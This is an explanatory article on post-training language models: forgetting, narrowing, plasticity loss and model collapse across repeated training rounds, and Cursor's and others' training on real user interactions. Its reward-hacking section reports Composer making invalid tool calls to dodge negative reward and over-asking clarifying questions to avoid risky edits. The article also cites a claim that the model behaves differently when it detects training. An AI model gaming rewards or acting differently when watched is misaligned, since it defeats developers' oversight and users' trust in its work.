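On-policy distillation also provides far more information than a pass or failure, because it scores every token. In Qwen team results that Thinking Machines quotes, it raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. However, the method needs a teacher that can already do the task, and someone has to pay to train it. Self-distillation tries to avoid this by giving the same model extra information and using it as the teacher.

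### How much depends on the learning rate

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always cause as much damage as it did in the Qwen3-32B experiment. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (ICLR 2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general abilities, while performance on the new task stayed about the same. Neither this nor any other method they tested, including LoRA and averaging the old and new weights, removed the loss in every case. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports the same pattern for Llama-3.1-8B, where larger learning rates could improve the new skill but caused substantial losses elsewhere.

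The length of training matters too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 long mathematical solutions. Its instruction-following score fell below the original 64.2% after one pass through the data, but reached 68.9% after eight. Scores fell broadly only when training combined a high, constant learning rate with 16 passes. But Ren and colleagues started from a pretrained model that had not yet had instruction training, so it had less instruction-following ability to lose than the Qwen3 models in Thinking Machines' experiments. Their model also became more likely to answer harmful requests.

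### Spotting staleness during a run

In Song and colleagues' tests, several runs improved on both training and held-out problems before they collapsed, so rising reward is not enough to show that a run is healthy. Comparing the probabilities that the generator and the trainer assign to the same attempts is more useful. Huang and colleagues saw the effective sample size fall first, then the KL divergence between the two models jump, and then the reward drop. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before each collapse. *BAPO* (2025) reports that with staler data, clipping affects more tokens and the model's outputs lose variety faster. Song and colleagues also tested whether successive gradients start to point the same way, but near the boundary this warning came only shortly before the collapse.

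A developer should start by checking whether the generator and the trainer agree when they have identical weights. If they don't, the cause is the software, and the developer can switch to FP16 or calculate the last layer more precisely. If they agree at first but drift apart between refreshes, the developer needs to refresh the generator's weights more often or lower the learning rate. Under Song and colleagues' rule, doubling the refresh interval requires roughly halving the learning rate. The trainer can also adjust the learning rate automatically. Huang and colleagues' method makes it proportional to the square root of the effective sample size, so it halves when the effective sample size drops to a quarter of its on-policy level. A lower rate may only postpone a collapse, so the developer still has to test the settings over the full planned length of training.

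The developer also needs a fixed set of other tests, especially when training continues for many rounds, because none of these measurements shows whether the model is losing abilities that the training tasks don't use. Discarding stale attempts is practical only where new ones are easy to collect. Cursor has enough users to keep collecting fresh data, but a company with a few hundred real attempts would have more reason to use a method like OAPL, which can learn from old ones.

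## What repeated training rounds do to a model

After releasing a model, developers usually collect new tasks and attempts and train it again, often starting from the released weights. Damage from one round then carries over into the next. If each round reduced a model's remaining translation ability by 2%, tests before and after one round might not detect the loss, but after 12 rounds the model would have only 78% of its original ability.

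Repeated training can damage a model in four ways, and each calls for a different test:

| Damage | How it happens | How a developer can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Training on new tasks changes behaviour on old ones | Scores fall on a fixed set of tests outside the training tasks |
| Narrowing | Training reinforces approaches the model already uses often | Answers to the same question become more alike |
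| Loss of plasticity (the ability to learn) | Parts of the network stop contributing, though the cause is not settled | A copy of the model learns a fixed new task more slowly than before |
| Collapse on self-generated text | Each sample misses some rare material, so the next model never sees it | Rare facts, words and styles disappear from the output |

Online training reduces forgetting but does much less about the other three.

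### Forgetting skills outside the training tasks

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget during reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with pass/fail rewards and no KL penalty. A model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task.

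As the Qwen model learned a new task through reinforcement learning, its scores hardly changed on six unrelated benchmarks of abilities such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. With supervised fine-tuning, it reached similar accuracy on the task only by losing some of those abilities. When the task was mathematics, even a small gain from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

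The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting and trained models' outputs on the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. Developers can measure it during training without testing every old skill.

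Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because it adjusts how often the model produces solutions it already produces. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 50% of its attempts, by geometry in 20% and by trial and error in 10%, and fails in the other 20%. It could reach a perfect pass rate by dropping the failures and scaling up the rest in proportion, to 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. The KL divergence of the new outputs from the old ones would then be 0.32 bits. Supervised training on demonstrations that all use trial and error could also reach a perfect pass rate, but the divergence would be 3.3 bits.

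Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training converges to the solution closest to the starting model among those that always pass. If the starting model passes at a rate of p, that solution is −log₂ p bits away, which is also the information in one pass. Even online training therefore has to move the model further on hard problems, by at least 6.6 bits at a pass rate of 1%. The proof measures divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicts forgetting, but in the image experiment both directions predicted it almost equally well.

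Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether using fresh attempts or learning from failures limits forgetting. They compared four methods on the chemistry questions, one for each combination of the two factors. Models trained on fresh attempts forgot little, and models trained on fixed data forgot more, whether or not they learned from failures.

Supervised training can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if its data are close enough to what the model would have written. In the image experiment, the researchers could calculate which correct labels required the smallest change, and a network trained on those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small Qwen model and Google's Gemma on solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The small Qwen model forgot much less than Gemma, whose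 own writing was presumably less like the solutions.

Reducing forgetting also doesn't require newly generated data at every step. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), supervised training on outputs saved from the starting model led to severe forgetting, as in Thinking Machines' experiment with saved answers. Generating new outputs at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting.

Divergence in the outputs probably doesn't fully explain forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case in which reinforcement learning changed a model's outputs more than supervised fine-tuning did, but preserved more of its earlier abilities. The internal circuits behind those abilities had changed less under reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger divergence does damage, or whether their rule holds for the largest models.

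### How much released models have forgotten

Controlled experiments can exaggerate a problem that developers have learned to avoid. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore used 12 benchmarks to compare models before and after training. They tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method, most of them publicly released.

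They tracked individual questions because an average can hide losses. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after training, but 10% of its answers have changed from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. Some of these changes are luck. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, its 30% of wrong answers imply that it guessed another 10% correctly. It would get 30% of those wrong the second time by chance, which is 3% of all questions. Subtracting that 3% from the 10% that changed from right to wrong gives an estimate of 7% for real forgetting.

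By this measure, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models usually forgot less. Models trained on narrow data, such as only code, forgot more than those trained on a mixture. Some of what looked like forgetting was a change in how models answered. Coding models, for example, put their answers inside Python programs. These models may still have the knowledge, which probably makes the damage easier to repair.

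Harmon and colleagues found similar amounts of forgetting after reinforcement learning and supervised training on reasoning. This seems to conflict with *RL's Razor*, but the released models they surveyed differed in their data and starting points as well as in the training method. *RL's Razor* used the same prompts for both methods and compared models with equal gains, so its result is stronger evidence about the effect of the method. Harmon and colleagues' survey more closely reflects what users receive, partly because developers have probably discarded the runs with obvious losses.

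### When one round follows another

Small losses in earlier skills can build up when a developer trains a model on one skill after another. *CARE-RL* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that went through reinforcement learning on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics. The first round raised its instruction-following score from 28.7 to 38.6. The score fell to 36.9 after the chat round and 36.7 after the mathematics round, so the later rounds removed about a fifth of the gain.

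The order of training rounds can matter a lot. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), training on question answering after mathematics damaged the model's mathematical ability, but training in the reverse order left question answering largely stable. A short round of further mathematics training restored most of the lost ability without much effect on question answering. This suggests the model had not lost the skill entirely, since relearning it from nothing would have taken longer.

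*ReSI-Math* (2026) trained models on a few problems one at a time and found that retraining them on an earlier problem sometimes suppressed what they had learned from later problems, though some of these losses were temporary.

A model trained with reinforcement learning on a sequence of tasks may forget nothing and still perform worse than one trained on all the tasks at once. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) makes this point and compares the two kinds of model. Without that comparison, a developer could wrongly judge the training a success because the model retained its skills, even if it learned little in later rounds.

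### Narrowing

A model can keep its test scores while its outputs become less varied. Researchers usually measure this with entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token. Entropy is zero when the model always chooses the same token, and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and no others are possible.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without any measures to preserve entropy. Accuracy on held-out problems followed the curve

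R = −a · e^H + b

where R is accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.65, for example, accuracy would be 29% at an entropy of 0.6, 38% at 0.3 and 45% at zero. The model has then used up its variety, so 45% is the ceiling.

On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, both figures were above 90%, so the last two thirds of training changed little.

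Entropy falls because training reinforces the model's preferred approaches more often. Suppose a model uses algebra in 60% of its attempts and geometry in 20%, and both always work. In a group of 16 attempts, about ten successes reinforce algebra and only about three reinforce geometry, so the model shifts towards algebra even though it is no better. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the most common of several equally good approaches eventually replaces the others. The result that every successful approach keeps its share therefore holds only in an idealised case. Cui and colleagues show that a successful rare choice raises entropy, but such successes are too infrequent to offset the other updates.

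Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* that clipping adds to the loss of entropy under standard settings. The limit on how far a token's probability can rise reduces entropy by more than the limit on how far it can fall increases it.

Later experiments support the link between low entropy and low variety, but not the idea that a model must lose entropy to become more accurate. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an extra reward for uncertainty that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary run, which had improved quickly and then levelled off.

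During training on mathematics, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy also varied by test. It was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, +0.63 on instruction following, and weaker on most of the mathematics tests. Cui and colleagues' formula therefore seems to describe training without intervention, and it does not set a limit on what training can achieve.

Cui and colleagues raised the ceiling on performance by limiting updates on the small share of tokens that reduce entropy the most. The *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, the training software, lists average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

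Entropy can also rise too high. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes outputs becoming so random that noise obscures the reward. It found that raising the upper clipping limit, a common remedy for falling entropy, did not prevent a later stall. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends recording entropy from the first step. Its search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring, and attempts to fix this made entropy rise sharply before the run settled between the two extremes.

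A narrower model may be better for someone who wants one good answer, but it is at a disadvantage in the next round of training because it has fewer approaches to try on problems that its most common one can't solve. Pass@k at large k can fall for the same reason. Jin and colleagues also found that training made the model more confident in both its right and its wrong answers and reduced the difference in confidence between the two, so its confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer is correct.

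A model narrows even when it trains only on fresh attempts, because each batch comes from a model that is already a little narrower. Reusing attempts makes the narrowing worse. When Jin and colleagues made four updates per batch instead of one, entropy fell faster and pass@64 declined, while average accuracy on mathematics tests improved by less than one percentage point.

### Losing the ability to learn

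A network can also become worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated this with a long series of simple tasks. Each task was to tell apart photographs of a new pair of object types, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a network that could still learn should have been just as accurate on later ones. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th many did about as well as a linear model, or worse.

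They also used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Even when nothing about the task changed, the robot's performance improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every time, and most of the network's units had become almost inactive. This happened even though PPO trains online, on fresh attempts.

Two remedies worked in these experiments. One was a penalty that kept the weights small. The other, called continual backpropagation, regularly gave new random weights to a tiny share of the least-used units.

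These networks were small and had no pretraining, so they are weak evidence about language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then started again with the first. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

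At first, the larger models became better at learning Vietnamese because practice with other languages helped. Eventually all the models became worse at it, the smallest after one cycle and an 83-million-parameter model after seven. Doubling a model's size delayed the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The fitted rule predicts that the decline would begin at 1.8 trillion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and at 9 trillion for a 7-billion-parameter model. This agrees with earlier work, in which billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent decline by that point.

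The same rule gives about 540 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters, but this extrapolates to more than 3,000 times the size of the largest model tested. The decline was also slight compared with the failure of the walking robot. It appeared even when the languages were mixed throughout, so abrupt changes of task can't be the only cause. Inactive units, growing weights and faulty attention patterns became more common in many of the models, but none of them reliably correlated with the loss.

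There is less evidence about reinforcement learning for language models. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that training on chat or mathematics could reduce the gains from later training on the other, an effect it calls rigidity. The model may have lost some of its ability to learn, or its outputs may have narrowed, so that it tries fewer approaches and finds fewer successes to reinforce. A developer could distinguish these explanations by giving a copy of the model supervised training on a new task. If the copy learns normally from demonstrations, the model has lost variety rather than the ability to learn.

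### Training on unfiltered output

Collapse on self-generated text can happen without any reward. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on text written by the previous generation. Rare material disappears first. If a phrase appears in one text in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 texts will miss it 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample that misses the phrase has no examples of it to learn from, so later generations are unlikely to recover it. Imperfect training and the limits of the model add errors that also build up.

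They tested this by fine-tuning a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then on its own continuations of those articles, and so on. Later generations produced more of the text that the first model considered likely, along with some strange text that the first model would never have written. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

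The result drew wide attention because much of the text on the web now comes from AI. But the experiment replaced all or most of the original data in each generation, which developers don't need to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when generated text accumulated alongside the original data.

Generated text can harm a model without causing collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which training on too much of it produced a worse model than training on the original data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which a share of generated text as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. These findings are compatible because the first paper's definition of collapse requires performance to keep getting worse, while the second's requires only that more data stop helping.

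Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards also trains a model on its own text, but the verifier adds outside information, which is how R1-Zero could improve by training on its own attempts. This protection depends on the verifier's accuracy. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that a model trained on filtered text gradually comes to share the verifier's mistakes instead of amplifying its own. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites a result in which success depends on how often the verifier accepts right and wrong labels, much as it does in Rad and colleagues' rule.

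The source of the information matters much more here than how fresh the text is. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, each generation trained on text from the latest model, and performance still fell. Self-distillation can also lead to collapse if the extra information it relies on is poor.

### What developers do between rounds

The most thorough precaution is to return to an earlier checkpoint and train again on old and new tasks together. This removes the forgetting, narrowing and lost plasticity that built up after the checkpoint, but the developer has to repeat the earlier training. Restarting from random weights is not practical for a language model. In *FIRE* (2026), models that restarted from scratch did worse than models that continued training, even though the continued models had lost some plasticity.

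Mixing old material into the new round takes less compute. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses this in a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one. In that model, supervised training on only new data eventually removes the old behaviour, but if 10% of the data is old, the old behaviour keeps a 10% share. For reinforcement learning, keeping the old tasks makes more sense than keeping the old attempts, because the current model can make fresh attempts at them.

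Developers can also choose the order of the rounds. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of Nvidia models, argued for training one field at a time, because models tend not to forget earlier skills during reinforcement learning and each field can have its own settings. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) added a step to recover abilities that have declined. Training starts with instruction following, then combines tool use, science and answer formats. The recovery step comes next and uses on-policy distillation from several specialised teachers. Four more rounds then cover human preferences, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering.

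Merging models is simpler, since it only requires averaging the weights from before and after training. Harmon and colleagues found it unreliable, because adding even a small share of the earlier weights made two of three models worse and improved the third slightly. However, they averaged only two checkpoints at a time, while other researchers often combine eight or more.

Distillation from earlier stages has become a common way to recover skills that a model loses during later training. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, says that training for one objective after another can gradually weaken earlier skills. The model's developers therefore finish with a round that uses the final checkpoints from previous stages as teachers. The model answers prompts from each teacher's training set, with only one attempt per prompt because the teacher's scores don't depend on comparing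 attempts. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as a memory of an earlier training stage, and reports that DeepSeek-V4 also uses several teachers to combine its specialists.

Distillation can transfer only what the teacher model can still do, so if every saved checkpoint dates from after the model's range of approaches narrowed, distillation will restore test scores but not the lost approaches. Developers who expect to train a model for many rounds therefore have reason to keep an early checkpoint, the original data and the old tasks, even when the latest model does better on every test.

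## Training a model on its real use

Some developers now train models on their customers' work, in rounds only hours apart. The best-documented examples come from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. SpaceX has since renamed it Grok Build, according to Smith's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026). Two of Cursor's models, Tab and Composer, learn online in both senses of the word, because they train on fresh attempts by the current version and those attempts are work for real users.

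### Suggestions that users accept or reject

Cursor Tab runs whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor. It either shows a suggested edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab, or shows nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion's chance of acceptance is p, showing it earns on average

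0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code.

A simpler solution is a separate filter that hides weak suggestions. GitHub Copilot used one in 2022, a small model with 11 inputs that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold weak suggestions, so that the decision could draw on the model's internal representation of the code.

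After each update, the users' reactions collected so far are to an older version of the model, so Cursor releases the new version and collects new reactions before updating again. In 2025, each release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the model seems mainly to have learned which suggestions to withhold.

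### An agent with a new version every five hours

Composer is a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands to carry out a request. In March 2026 Cursor described training it on real use as well. The loop in Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* has five steps:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Convert the users' reactions into rewards.
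3. Update all the model's weights.
4. Test the new version for regressions, including on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineering work.
5. Release the new version if the results are good.

The whole loop takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version being trained. The rewards are still noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one:

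| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Training on real use only supplements simulated practice. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the next version's main training run, which used simulated coding sessions. The model attempted each task several times, in environments that the trainer could copy or save partway through.

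The user is the hardest part of a session to simulate, and training on real use provides real users. Simulated computers can also be imperfect. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell whether an environment is real and that it behaves differently during training.

### Reward hacking in production

Composer exploited flaws in its reward during real use. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

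In a less obvious case, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

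Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in real use but also more likely to be caught, because users who need working code will complain. Each attempted hack then serves as a bug report. This argument is convincing for hacks that annoy users, but a hack that leaves them satisfied, such as code that works today but contains a hidden bug, would produce no complaint. Cursor had to think of tracking how often the model edited code before it found the problem with clarifying questions.

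### Learning from corrections and from rides

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes Tencent's code-completion system, which learns from what users write instead of from whether they accept a suggestion. When the completion model receives a request, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It waits until the programmer has finished working there, then takes the code now between them as the right answer. A second model shortens this to the piece the user needed at that moment, and further checks remove errors and passwords. Supervised fine-tuning on the results teaches the completion model what it should have suggested, which is far more information than an acceptance or a rejection provides.

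Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it was 37.6% with this training and 25.0% without it. But the share of users' code that came from the model rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. The system favours suggestions short enough to check within seconds, which may have made them easier to accept without saving much more typing. The five-month rise also came largely from better data selection and cleaning, and the main experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 examples. These results are therefore better evidence that users' corrections make good training data than that a model keeps improving as corrections accumulate.

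*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement in which the developer updates the model on its own servers, using the text of users' sessions without scores or annotations.

Training a system on its real use has also worked outside language models. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues that deployed systems should keep learning, describes the system that the ride-hailing company Lyft uses to match drivers with riders. Since 2021, the system has updated its estimates from the results of its own matches, which has brought in more than $30 million a year in additional revenue and shortened pickup times. Before the full release, Lyft tested the system by alternating between it and the old one. Giving it to half the riders in a city would have made the comparison unreliable, because both halves would have drawn on the same drivers.

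### What the successful cases have in common

| System | Feedback | Volume | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted or rejected suggestion | Over 400 million requests a day | Seconds |
| Composer | Edits kept, follow-up messages | Billions of tokens per update | Under an hour |
| Tencent's code completion | The user's final code | About 2.7 million requests a day | Minutes to hours |
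| Lyft | Results of matches | Hundreds of millions of matches a year | Soon after each match |

Each system has one objective for all its users, many similar decisions, and quick feedback. Patel observes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that nobody has yet released a model that learns different things for different users in this way. He also estimates that developers use 30–50% of their compute to serve users, and considers it a waste that serving them does so little to improve the models.

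Much of that data exists nowhere else, which is a good reason to want it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, points out that the web is full of advice about tasks such as raising money for a company but has few step-by-step records of people doing them. He argues that simulation can't supply these records, because it would have to predict the preferences of customers and competitors, which become known only when they act. Some of this data may be easier to simulate than he suggests, as the imitation web applications show, but simulating a particular customer still requires information about that customer.

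Most jobs, however, lack the conditions that make Cursor's training work.

### A real task happens once

Suppose a model offers a supplier $40,000 for a shipment and the supplier refuses. The model can't go back and try 15 other offers. Behdin and colleagues use a mathematical description of learning with this restriction. In it, the world's response depends on everything that has happened so far, so the model never meets exactly the same situation twice.

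GRPO needs a group of attempts at the same task, but in real use the model attempts each task only once. The trainer can use another baseline, such as the average result on other tasks, but this adds noise when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 10%. A group of attempts at one task would reveal that task's success rate, and the variance around it would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The variance around the overall average of 50% is 0.25. With that average as the baseline, the model would need roughly 2.8 times as many attempts to learn equally reliably, because much of the variation in results would come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than the quality of the model's work.

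A second model that predicts each task's difficulty, as in PPO, could remove most of this extra noise, but it would have to learn from the same few tasks. Cursor Tab mostly avoids the problem because showing no suggestion always earns a reward of zero, so every suggestion can be compared with zero.

### Results arrive late and have many causes

Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for hours between reactions. Feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, since the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

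For other work the delay is far longer. If a company released a new version every five hours and learned the result of a decision after six months, the version that made the decision would be nearly 900 updates behind the current one. The importance ratio can't reliably correct for a change that large.

Late results are also harder to explain. If a model recommends lower prices and sales rise over the next six months, the cause may be the prices, the season or a competitor's closure. Dong and colleagues expect the same problem in software projects that last weeks, where many suggestions contribute to the final code and it is unclear which helped.

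Behdin and colleagues reply that a system can learn from changes in its chances of success along the way, without waiting for the final reward. For example, a sales agent could learn from a customer agreeing to a second meeting. This works if second meetings predict sales, which someone has to establish from earlier results.

### Users are a weak verifier

Unlike a test suite, users' reactions are not designed to check code. A programmer may accept a suggestion that contains a bug, or keep a poor edit because a deadline is close. Dong and colleagues warn that a user's final code may be a quick workaround, and that this problem will matter more as the model improves. At some point, training on such code would make the model worse.

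The mistakes users make when judging a model's work have patterns. For example, when users tend to accept confident explanations without reading the code, a model can earn reward by sounding confident. Random mistakes would mostly slow learning, as they do with other verifiers.

Many users also give no feedback. Behdin and colleagues compare a robot vacuum cleaner in a factory, where instruments can measure everything it does, with the same robot in a home, where someone reacts only occasionally. They accept that a system can't learn from a reward it never receives.

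Careful human feedback can catch what automatic tests miss. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. But a maintainer's review takes much more effort than pressing Tab, so it is much scarcer.

More efficient methods could make better use of scarce feedback. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a language model and a reward model as people's choices between answers came in. With fewer than 20,000 choices, they matched the results of ordinary offline training on 200,000. Their method tracks what the reward model is unsure about and uses this to guide exploration. A model negotiating with a supplier has much less freedom to try things just to learn from them.

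### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose a company's model succeeds at 50% of its tasks, and an update raises this to 52%. To measure the improvement, the company randomly assigns tasks to the old and new versions. With 100 tasks per version, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so this test would not reliably detect a 2-point improvement.

A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The difference then has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which requires this many tasks per version:

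n = 2.8² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For a company with 200 tasks a week, split between the versions, the results are:

| Improvement | Tasks per version | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% → 52% | 9,800 | 98 weeks |
| 50% → 55% | 1,560 | 16 weeks |
| 50% → 60% | 380 | 4 weeks |
| 50% → 70% | 90 | 1 week |

The company could confirm a large improvement within a month but would need almost two years to confirm a small one. By then it would probably have replaced the underlying model. Cursor Tab handles about 4,600 requests a second, so it receives 19,600 in around four seconds. A real test would take longer, because many requests produce no suggestion and one programmer's requests resemble each other. Cursor can still detect changes that a small company could not.

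Training doesn't require proof that every update helped, because many small, noisy steps can add up to an improvement. But the noise that makes a benefit hard to prove also affects the updates. Suppose that phoning customers before sending a quote raises the success rate from 50% to 52%. After 2,500 tasks (about three months of work), half of them with a call, the benefit would only equal one standard error. Training would also be adjusting hundreds of other habits based on the same results.

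People can often learn from a single example. In *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, contrasts a model that summarises documents with an employee. The model sees thousands of documents and can learn gradually from feedback, whereas the employee may hear an instruction once and has to follow it from then on.

### The world changes

A company that spends two years comparing versions has a further problem, which is that its customers and products will have changed in the meantime. Behdin and colleagues list four kinds of change after release:

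- The system's own actions change its surroundings. When Lyft assigns a driver to a ride, that driver ends up somewhere else.
- Outside conditions change, as when a software library gets a new version.
- The goals change, for example because of a new regulation.
- Situations arise that never came up in training.

They conclude that a system should keep learning after release if it still receives a trustworthy reward and couldn't realistically have learned a perfect strategy beforehand. A program that has solved checkers doesn't need to keep learning, but almost any system that works with people does. They suggest that developers ask whether feedback keeps arriving, whether performance declines without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is expensive, slow or insufficient.

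Periodic retraining is a form of continual learning, but proponents of learning during use think it adapts a system too slowly when people have to decide when and how to retrain. In a toy simulation of a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, a fixed controller eventually fails, while one that continues to learn keeps working.

Their argument is strongest for products like Cursor Tab, and they limit it to cases with a reliable reward. But their examples don't show how much of the benefit comes from training continuously. The Tab figures compare a new model with its predecessor, so a single round of training on users' reactions might have achieved much of the same gain. For a company with 200 tasks a week, rapid change is a reason to keep learning, but it also makes learning harder, because old results become outdated before there are enough of them.

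### One set of weights for everyone

Cloud services keep costs down by using the same weights for all their customers. An update based on one company's habits would affect every other company, and companies' habits sometimes conflict. For example, one firm may want long comments in its code while another wants none. A model trained on all customers' use averages over such differences and learns mainly what users have in common. Shared training also risks passing on private information, so Dong and colleagues call for strict anonymisation of users' code.

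A separate adapter for each customer would avoid most of this. The smallest adapter in Schulman's experiments had 3 million parameters, for a model with 8 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter takes up 6 megabytes and the full model 16 gigabytes. Adapters for a million customers would fit in 6 terabytes, and they could all share the same underlying model. An update that damaged a skill would affect only one customer.

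An adapter this small might run out of capacity after years of training on one company's tasks. Adapters also worsen the shortage of data, since each one learns only from its own customer's tasks. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and a large engineering department might supply enough interactions to train one.

Baseten expects thousands of specialised models to become the norm, arguing that the more a model has learned, the more each update can damage. Forgetting is a real problem when updating a general model, but Baseten sells hosting for many models and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. A model specialised in insurance claims would still need enough claims to learn from.

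The system could also create its own training tasks for each customer after release, but it would have to build reliable checks for unfamiliar work without the developer's engineers to inspect them. Simulated practice could help it learn more from a customer's few real examples. Notes and long contexts can let it adapt without changing its weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed weights improved by storing feedback from their work, and the stored lessons also helped other models.

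### Every update needs testing

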